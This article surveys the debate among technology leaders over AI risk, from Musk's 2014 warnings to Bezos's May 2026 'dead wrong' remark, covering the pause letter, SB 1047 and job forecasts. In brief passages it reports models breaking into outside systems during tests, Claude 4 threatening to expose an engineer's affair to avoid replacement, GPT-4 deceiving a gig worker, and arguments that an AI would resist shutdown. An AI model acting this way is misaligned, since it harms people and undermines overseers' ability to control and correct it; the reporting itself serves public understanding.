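# Jeff Bezos's statement that people who fear AI are "dead wrong", and the public debate between technology leaders over AI risk

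## What Bezos said in May 2026 and what is in dispute

On 20 May 2026, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos told the American business channel CNBC that people who fear artificial intelligence are "dead wrong". His remark is part of a public argument among technology executives that dates back to 2014. They disagree about whether AI could escape human control or help people kill on a large scale, whether it will eliminate large numbers of jobs, and what governments should do about these risks. Most of them build AI, sell equipment for it or fund it.

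Many readers saw the phrase "dead wrong" in a form that Bezos never spoke. Reporters joined it to a sentence from much later in the interview, headline writers added "doomsayers", and at least one outlet gave the wrong year for the interview.

### The exchange on *Squawk Box*

Bezos was speaking live to Andrew Ross Sorkin on CNBC's morning programme *Squawk Box*, from the rocket factory of his space company, Blue Origin, in Merritt Island, Florida. According to the unofficial transcript from CNBC (2026), the two men began with wealth and taxes, and Bezos ended an answer about American entrepreneurs by saying that people should have "so much optimism about the future". Sorkin said he wanted to talk about optimism because some people were "very fearful" about AI. Bezos replied that he was "very aware of this" and added, "I think those people are dead wrong." Sorkin promised to come back to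 it in a second and asked whether Bezos had a relationship with President Trump.

That is the entire exchange. Sorkin had not said what these people were afraid of, and Bezos did not ask.

The conversation then moved to Trump, Bezos's plans to give away most of his fortune, layoffs at *The Washington Post* (which he owns), an Amazon documentary about Melania Trump, and data centres in orbit. Bezos himself brought it back to AI, reminding Sorkin of the optimism he had mentioned "a minute ago". He said that many people "are afraid that AI is going to take their job", but he expected a labour shortage instead. Sorkin brought up Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whom students had just booed for talking about AI in a commencement speech. Bezos blamed the students' fear on "so many smart people" who keep predicting the end of radiologists and software engineers. "These people are wrong,"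 he said, adding that AI would "elevate" the radiologists and engineers.

Bezos called people who fear AI "dead wrong", though nobody had specified what they feared, and called forecasters who had made a particular prediction about work "wrong". Sorkin pressed him on jobs, citing layoffs at Amazon, which Bezos said were "not because of AI". The rest of what Bezos said about AI's effects concerned work, prices, investment and the uses of the technology. Neither man mentioned human extinction or AI escaping its operators' control, and neither used the word "doomer".

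### One quotation out of two

The same day, *Bezos defends billionaires, hypes AI, talks taxes and praises Trump*, by CNBC's own reporters Breuninger and Palmer, said that Bezos was dismissing fears of job displacement. It quoted "I think those people are dead wrong" as his view of "AI's naysayers" and followed it directly with "What's really going to happen". In the transcript, "dead wrong" comes several topics earlier, and the sentence just before "what's really going to happen" is "These people are wrong". TechRadar's *I think those people are dead wrong* printed the same pair of sentences and called his targets "doom-mongerers", which was its own word. Two days after the interview, eWeek's *Jeff Bezos* (2026) used its own label, "AI Doomsayers", in the headline.

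The splice does not grossly distort what Bezos meant. He tied his earlier optimism to the fear of losing work, and three weeks later he made much the same point to the *Financial Times*, saying that people "jumping to the conclusion that the jobs are all going to go away" were "just wrong". He was probably thinking of jobs the first time too, but that is an inference, which the joined quotation hides. The joined quotation also omits the radiologists and engineers, so "all of these people", whom AI is supposed to elevate, seems to mean the naysayers.

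The broader reading, that Bezos was dismissing warnings of catastrophe, has much less support. He may well think those warnings are mistaken. He had been optimistic about AI since at least 2017, when he described machine learning as solving problems from science fiction (World Economic Forum, *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos says we're living in "a golden age"*, 2017). But he did not address warnings of catastrophe on *Squawk Box*, and his short reply to a remark about unspecified fear is not enough to show what he thinks about extinction.

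The wrong date comes from TechRadar's *I think these people are just wrong*, the June 2026 article that relayed his *Financial Times* remarks. It says that he spoke to CNBC "in May 2025". CNBC's transcript is dated 20 May 2026, and the Miami Herald also dates the interview to 20 May. In the interview, Bezos mentions that the *Post* has just won the Pulitzer Prize for Public Service, which eWeek identifies as the 2026 award, so he could not have been speaking in May 2025.

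### The people arguing

Eight names recur in the dispute.

- Jeff Bezos is Amazon's founder and executive chairman, and co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, a start-up that builds AI tools for engineers.
- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.
- Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
- Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
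- Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading seller of the chips on which companies train AI.
- Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, helped to found OpenAI and later became a rival of it.
- Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook, which trains large models of its own.
- Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and now speaks mainly as a philanthropist.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis lead frontier labs, the industry's term for companies that train the most capable models. Nearly everyone on the list has a financial stake in the outcome, though they don't all gain from the same one. Nvidia sells more chips when more people train models. *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck* (Murray-Sterzel, 2026) reports that Amazon planned more than $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres. Prometheus had raised $12 billion by June. The Washington Examiner's *Bezos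 says AI will create labor shortages, not unemployment* reprinted a passage in which Senator Bernie Sanders counted Musk, Altman and Amodei among the moguls "whose companies are positioned to dominate the industry". These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that anyone's forecast is wrong.

### What "doomer" runs together

"Doomer" started as internet slang for people who were fatalistic about things like peak oil and overpopulation. In arguments over AI, it is a mostly hostile label for someone who expects disaster or warns of it. When Gates published a long essay about his worries over AI in August 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026) predicted pushback from the many people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration who blame "doomer" attitudes. The label is unhelpful because it covers several quite different beliefs,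 and the evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

Most talk of extinction rests on the belief that people could lose control of AI, meaning that AI systems would act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported. Altman called OpenAI's breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These breaches are only a partial example of lost control, because the models went beyond what their operators intended but the operators could still stop them. The belief would gain support if models resisted or evaded correction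 as they grew more capable, and would lose it if hostile testers failed to make a succession of stronger models exceed their limits.

Misuse means a person using an AI model to do harm, even if the model is fully obedient. Misuse and loss of control together make up catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage. (Existential risk is the part of this that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all cite cyberattacks and biological weapons. The current disagreement is about whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Huang argues that open models give defenders more tools. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open models,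 though he does not call for a blanket ban. A run of serious attacks that the attackers could not have managed without AI would support the fear of misuse, while evidence that defenders repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them would count against it.

The mass displacement claim is that workers will lose jobs, or never get hired, because AI does the work. Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years; Bezos predicts the reverse. Rising unemployment and falling recruitment in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the rest, would support the claim, while rising pay and unfilled vacancies in those occupations would count against it. It is odd to give this belief the same label as loss of control, because employers replace staff with systems that reliably do as they are told. The more reliably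 AI follows instructions, the stronger the case for displacement. Jobs reports don't measure whether a future model would obey its operators.

Some also suspect a bubble, in which investors have paid more for AI companies than those companies' earnings will ever justify. Widespread write-offs would confirm this suspicion, and revenues that catch up with the bills for data centres would refute it. The headline of Fortune's *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025) reported that Bezos accepted, in October 2025, that AI was in a bubble. Quartz (2026) reported that he "dismissed concerns" about one in the May interview. Both accounts are fair, because in May he disputed the harm a bubble would do and left open whether there was one. He told Sorkin that "every experiment is getting funded", including bad ideas, and that even if this did turn out to be a bubble nobody should worry, because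 the good ideas would pay for the losers.

The call for regulation is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans that the heads of the three leading labs had each published by July 2026. Amodei wants a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with power to block a model's release. Hassabis prefers a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, with voluntary reviews that could become binding rules. Altman proposes an American-led international forum modelled on the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna. Musk, who seldom agrees with his competitors, praised Hassabis's plan. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, because a large lab can afford a certification process that would bankrupt a start-up. The case for rules grows stronger if outside testers catch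 dangerous behaviour that developers missed or concealed, and weaker if the rules mostly keep small rivals out of the market. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the models' behaviour in the break-ins "a warning shot". Bezos's one comment on regulation in May was that prices would fall if governments did not "hamstring" AI with it "too early".

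A slowdown means deliberately improving AI more slowly than is possible. This goes further than regulation, and a person can want one without the other. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask Washington to help create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. Altman, long an advocate of acceleration, said after the breach that developers "may have to pace" their work. He wants governments to make that decision, while his company backs investment in open models, which others in the debate consider the hardest to contain.

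Zuckerberg combines the claims differently. He expects an "abundance of jobs" (Fore, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*). The great danger he sees in AI is the concentration of power in a few companies and governments. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that he made this argument days after a Meta model had hacked another company. In his essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he writes that he is surprised that talk among AI developers is "so filled with doom", and that he does not understand why anyone who thinks AI will eliminate most jobs "and much of humanity's relevance" would rush to build it. That is a fair question to put to Amodei, but it tests whether he means what he says, not whether he is right. One possible answer is that a lab that slows down alone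 loses ground to rivals who carry on.

Gates accepts nearly everything on the list. He expects AI to disrupt law, medicine, software and manufacturing, and he told Axios that the risks from cyberattacks, biology and AI control were "all like flashing either yellow or red" (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). Some of his worries are unrelated to catastrophe. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) lists stunted child development as one of the main three. He wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide if someone had one, but he does not think that will happen. Asked about the heads of the big technology companies and AI labs, he mentioned many of them by name and said, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned."

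## Technology leaders on AI danger, 2014 to 2024

In 2014, most of the people who publicly warned about AI worked in other fields. Stephen Hawking was a physicist, and Elon Musk ran companies that made cars and rockets. By the middle of 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2024, California's legislators gave them an AI bill to support or oppose.

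### Musk, Gates and the quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave his best-known warning on 24 October 2014, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI himself, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk replied that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was coming round to some regulatory oversight, as Silicon Republic reported. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, noted that Musk spoke with unusual force about a technology slipping out of its inventors' control.

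He offered little argument on stage, but he had named a source that August, when he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter. In the same post he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, a comparison that the World Economic Forum (2017) later recalled. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues roughly as follows. A machine could become much better than people at reaching whatever goal its makers give it. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the machine would have a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, even though nobody had asked it to do either. If the goal was slightly wrong, people might find out too late to correct it. Over the next ten years, critics attacked every step of this argument.

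Gates joined in on 28 January 2015, when a user in a Reddit question-and-answer session asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned", said he agreed with Musk, and added that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints the answer in full. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, without being superintelligent, and thought this would be good if people managed it well. He expected the danger to come a few decades later. Gates thus treated jobs and loss of control as separate issues, which many later speakers failed to do.

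Google co-founder Larry Page, whose company bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, was among those unconcerned about AI danger. The fullest account of his quarrel with Musk comes from Musk's April 2026 testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his account that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, dates the conversation to 2015 and reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of the insult.

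Musk is not an ideal witness to a conversation eleven years old, because he is a plaintiff seeking more than $150 billion. But the physicist Max Tegmark also reported the insult. He heard the two men argue at a party in the Napa Valley, and in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* he wrote that Page had accused Musk of being "specieist". Tegmark is a friendly witness, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from Musk. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) mentions that gift to cautious AI research. The harsher remark, about extinction being fine, rests on Musk's testimony. If Page did make it, he thought that digital minds would be acceptable successors to humanity. That view is compatible with every step of Bostrom's reasoning, and no test of an AI model could show it to be wrong.

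Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with a group of researchers in December 2015. They had agreed to build AI more safely than profit-driven companies such as Google and Facebook would, according to court evidence described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February 2015, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century as early as 2011.

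Some of the outsiders who raised the alarm about AI became builders themselves, which complicates the usual story that the builders eventually came to agree with the outsiders. They reasoned that somebody would make the technology anyway and that it had better be somebody careful. But computers were expensive, and by 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that a non-profit could not raise enough money. Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control, failed to get it and left in 2018, as Roytburg recounts. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial, the company's lawyer told the jury that it was "sour grapes". Musk argued in court that AI would end up "killing us all" unless people kept it away from profit-seekers. He then conceded that xAI, the company he founded in 2023, is a for-profit business, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported.

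### Zuckerberg and Musk, July 2017

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation, and called for swift regulation. He said he kept sounding the alarm, but people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, according to ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI*.

On Sunday 23 July, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears during a Facebook Live session. Zuckerberg said he didn't understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he found this negative and in some ways "pretty irresponsible". *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’* (Lui, 2017) presented this as an attack on Musk. Fortune (2017) pointed out a day later that Zuckerberg had not singled Musk out, though the question had been about him. On 25 July,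 Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Zuckerberg mentioned a prize-winning Facebook paper on AI the same day.

Zuckerberg argued that AI would improve people's lives in many ways within five to ten years, and that anyone arguing against AI was "arguing against safer cars". IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* read that line as a dig at Musk, the head of Tesla. Zuckerberg also said that people needed to be careful about what they built and how others would use it. But Musk wasn't arguing against safer cars, and was selling cars with driver assistance at the time. He feared machines far more capable than any car, and the good that a narrow system does is little guide to whether people could control a general one. Musk didn't make this point, however, and only questioned Zuckerberg's competence.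 Bezos sided with the optimists in 2018, when he said that an AI overlord was not something to worry about.

### The pause letter, March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March.

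The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key players. If the labs did not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit, that were strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

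They gave a mixture of reasons, asking in one paragraph whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, whether to automate away "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. A halt to training stronger models would most directly address the last of these, but would have done little for a translator whom GPT-4 could already undercut.

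The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter included Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*). Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures. It had trouble checking the early ones because someone shared the letter before it was ready and false names were added (Future of Life Institute, 2023, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*).

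Some people who took the danger seriously thought the request for a pause was hopeless. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, counts both Gates and Geoffrey Hinton among its critics. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's dangers, but he said that if the research did not happen in America it would happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, in which each lab might accept a pause that bound everyone but none wanted to stop alone.

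The Future of Life Institute agreed with that diagnosis. It suspected that the labs would welcome a pause but felt unable to start one. It also argued that very few organisations could train such models, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited as precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them. The length of the pause was the weak point, because six months had to be too short for China to gain from and long enough to set up regulators, auditors and safety rules. The institute admitted that the reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". No leading lab announced a pause.

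Musk founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter he signed, according to a Nevada filing reported in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. In April the *Financial Times* reported that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project. He presented xAI publicly on 12 July. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, quote Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and of a rival AI start-up, who looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a call for a pause while speeding up his own work.

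Musk explained that he had never expected a pause. He told a conference in Paris in June that he had wanted to call for one "for the record". On the evening of xAI's launch he said that he would press pause if he could, but that it did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. This reasoning is coherent, and it is the same reasoning that was behind OpenAI. It is also convenient for Musk, because a new company with no model yet would have lost nothing from a six-month ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4, and would have gained half a year on the leaders. Nobody else can know whether Musk thought of it that way.

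His position on government is harder to reconcile. In March he had signed a call for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. In July he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before moving to oversight, yet he predicted superintelligence within five or six years. His idea for growing an AI in a good way was to make it "maximally curious", so that it would favour humanity because humanity is interesting. But interest does not guarantee good treatment, since scientists also find mice interesting and experiment on them.

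### One sentence about extinction, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, and stressed that they were warning about technology they were building. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed.

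The heads of three leading AI labs had now publicly warned about the dangers of AI, as had two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for its underlying methods. Sceptics could no longer say, as they could nine years earlier, that the people who feared AI did not understand it.

The signatories had committed themselves to little. The sentence contains no date, probability or policy, and a lab's chief executive could sign it without delaying the next training run. The centre kept it short on purpose. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the centre wanted to show how many experts shared the concern. The lack of specifics allowed Gates and Hinton, who had both objected to the pause, to sign, along with Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two of the engineers with whom Musk launched xAI.

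### The replies of Andreessen, LeCun and Ng

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" a week after the extinction statement. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the third of the Turing Award winners, had been making a more technical case for years. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning team, criticized the motives of the large companies.

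Andreessen and LeCun both denied that a machine would have any reason to harm people. In the essay, on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen calls the fear a "category error". He argues that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no goals because it is not alive. LeCun told the BBC that worry about a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) contrasts that phrase with a survey of chief executives.

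Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, criticises Andreessen for psychoanalysing his opponents and hardly discussing the danger itself. Bostrom's argument does not require the machine to be alive. A chess program wants nothing, in Andreessen's sense, but it will still take its opponent's queen. Russell had made this point to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019. He described a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee and a person who might switch it off on the way. If the robot can disable that person, doing so is part of the best plan for fetching coffee, even if the robot has no survival instinct. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an aim without safeguards, and that engineers would correct the aim when they saw bad behaviour.

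Russell's example refutes the claim that AI needs human-like drives to be dangerous, but it doesn't refute LeCun's answer, which is about engineering. They still disagreed about how much warning developers would get before a mistake became irreversible, and whether a company with close competitors would stop when warned.

LeCun also thought that dangerous AI was a long way off. His slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024) list feats that AI could not yet match: a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours, a ten-year-old clears the dinner table at the first attempt, and a house cat plans complex actions. He argued that AI lacked memory, reasoning, the ability to plan at several levels of detail, and a model of how the world works, which it would not learn from text alone. He wanted a different design, in which machines plan their actions to fulfil an objective and are safe "by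 design, not by fine-tuning".

If LeCun was right about the limits of text, the danger was further off than the signatories of 2023 feared. Misuse would still be a risk, since a criminal can do harm with a system that cannot clear a table. LeCun's preferred machine, which plans towards an objective, is also the kind in Russell's coffee example, so its safety would depend on somebody writing the objective correctly.

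Andreessen's best point was to ask what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The extinction statement contains no answer. The Future of Life Institute had a partial answer in OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4, which described how testers got the model to trick a gig worker into solving a "prove you are human" puzzle. People had prompted the model to do this, so it is weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted, but a laboratory could repeat the test on the next model. Andreessen named no observation that would change his own mind, and no behaviour could disprove his argument that AI has no goals because it isn't alive.

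Andreessen then turned to motives, using a comparison from American prohibition. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while the "Bootleggers" made money by selling it illegally (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He thought that AI had both kinds, and that the Bootleggers often win in such movements. His example was the banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest American banks grew bigger. When people warned about AI while building it, he advised readers to "watch their actions, not their words".

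Ng made the charge more specific in an October 2023 interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. He said large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source models, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to help lobbyists win burdensome licensing rules. Ng could point to Altman's request to a Senate committee that May for an agency to license the most capable models. LeCun made a similar accusation in October, naming Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

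Hinton replied most sharply, saying that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the accusation. University professors such as Bengio and Russell had no products that a licence could protect either. The accusation could still be true of the companies, and critics have repeated versions of it after every later proposal for regulation. But the danger may be real even if companies exaggerate it, and the critics had interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving away the weights of its models.

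Andreessen agrees in his essay that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and would respond with existing criminal law and AI-assisted defence. Those remedies work best against attacks that leave time for a defence, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter someone planning to die. He considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and uses it as a reason to develop AI faster. He also calls people who expect mass unemployment "doomers", arguing that machines raise productivity and lower prices, so people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. Someone could accept this economic argument and still worry about losing control of AI.

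### SB 1047, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that proposed legal duties based on parts of these warnings. The sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that no start-up was likely to cross soon. A lower threshold applied to developers who spent more than $10 million modifying such a model.

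Before training a model of this size, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks, or comparably grave harm. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, outside auditors would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers. The bill did not require developers to obtain a licence, and it did not address jobs.

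The lab heads had signed the same statement in 2023, but their companies now took different positions. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, and that companies that left California would still be covered if they did business there. Google, which owns Hassabis's laboratory, also objected, as did Andreessen's firm and Meta, whose leaders had never signed the statement.

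Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, mainly to stop the state from suing over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them. In August, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk supported it a few days later, calling it a tough call. The bill would have covered models his own company was building, so this was one occasion when his advice on AI could have cost him money, though it would have burdened OpenAI too. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it without such hesitation.

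Ng and LeCun opposed the bill. Ng compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb, and argued that lawmakers should regulate how it is used. He and others also worried that the bill would harm open models, because their developers cannot control what other people do with them. Wiener had partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. The remaining disagreement is over whether a developer should be responsible for foreseeable misuse of a model it cannot recall.

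Most of the large companies fought the bill, even though it exempted nearly all their small competitors. This fits badly with the theory that large companies were spreading fear to obtain rules. A defender of Ng could answer that they wanted different rules, federal ones that they would help to write. Altman's request for a licensing agency is consistent with that, and OpenAI's conduct is at least consistent with his stated preference for national rules. But OpenAI's conduct also suggests that endorsing a "global priority" was easier than accepting an audit.

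The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. The companies had complained that the bill's requirements were too demanding, but Newsom's reasoning implied that a better law would have covered some models that Wiener had left out.

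## Amodei and Huang on white-collar jobs, 2025 to spring 2026

Until 2024, technology leaders argued mainly about catastrophe. The pause letter and Andreessen's essay also discussed jobs, but the extinction statement and SB 1047 did not. In May 2025, Dario Amodei gave a figure and a timeframe for job losses. Jensen Huang of Nvidia spent the next year telling audiences that Amodei was wrong.

### Amodei's forecast, May 2025

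By then AI companies had begun to sell agents, which carry out tasks with many steps instead of answering one question at a time, and so compete with office workers more directly than chatbots do. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer. Microsoft was laying off 6,000 people, and the security company CrowdStrike cited AI when it cut 5 percent of its staff. Axios included these examples in the article that carried Amodei's forecast. The article also mentioned that Anthropic's new model, Claude 4, had threatened in a test to expose an engineer's affair after reading that the engineer was about to replace it. That test might have been the headline in 2023, but the article was headlined "A white-collar bloodbath", and the debate that followed was about jobs.

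Amodei told Axios, in the reporters' paraphrase, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He restated the claim about jobs himself in January 2026, with the same time range but without the unemployment rate.

American unemployment was a little over 4 percent at the time. It had peaked at 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, so even the low end of Amodei's range would mean losses on the scale of a severe recession. The unemployment claim comes close to a checkable forecast because it has a measure, a threshold and a date, but "could" leaves its probability open, and nobody can call it wrong before mid-2030. The claim about jobs is harder to check because official statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar work.

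Axios printed no calculation connecting the two numbers. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so 10 percent unemployment would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work, and 20 percent about 27 million more. Halving the number of entry-level office jobs could hardly put 27 million people out of work on its own, so the top of the range seems to assume that the losses would spread beyond those jobs.

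Amodei hedged the forecast more fully in later statements than in the first. In July 2025 he said he was fairly confident about how fast the technology would improve but much less confident about how fast companies would adopt it. He also put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at "maybe 20 or 25%", and said that all his warnings would then look "totally silly". In January 2026 he complained that some critics had missed the time range and thought he was describing the present. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

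Amodei explained his forecast only briefly in the Axios interview. Anthropic's data showed that people mostly used its models to help them do their jobs, but he expected companies to move towards letting AI do the job itself in "as little as a couple of years or less". The reporters then predicted that employers would stop creating posts and stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace existing staff. That sequence would hurt people looking for a first job before anyone already employed, which may be why the forecast singles out entry-level work. The article's remark that AI differs from earlier technologies in its speed and breadth also came from the reporters, though Amodei made that case at length eight months later.

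Amodei proposed a remedy, a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn from the use of their models and redistribute it. He noted that this was against his financial interest. Axios suggested that the tax could raise trillions of dollars, but Amodei's later numbers make that look optimistic. In January 2026 he imagined AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year. Three percent of that is $90 billion a year, or $9,000 for each of 10 million unemployed people.

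### Huang's objections, June and July 2025

At a press briefing during the VivaTech trade show in Paris on 11 June 2025, a reporter asked Huang about the forecast. Huang said he "pretty much" disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025). He attributed three beliefs to Amodei: that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that it will put everyone out of work. Huang said the last belief "explains why they should be the only company building it". He wanted developers to work publicly and not "in a dark room".

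Amodei had forecast the loss of half of one class of jobs, not all jobs. Job losses also don't explain why Amodei would want only Anthropic to build AI, as Huang claimed they did, since workers would lose their jobs whichever company built it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had asked for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. A duty to publish test results does not keep rivals out of the market. Huang would have had a stronger case if he had cited Anthropic's support for export controls on chips, which are meant to hold back Chinese developers. Those controls also cost Nvidia sales, so the two companies already had a financial dispute before they argued about jobs.

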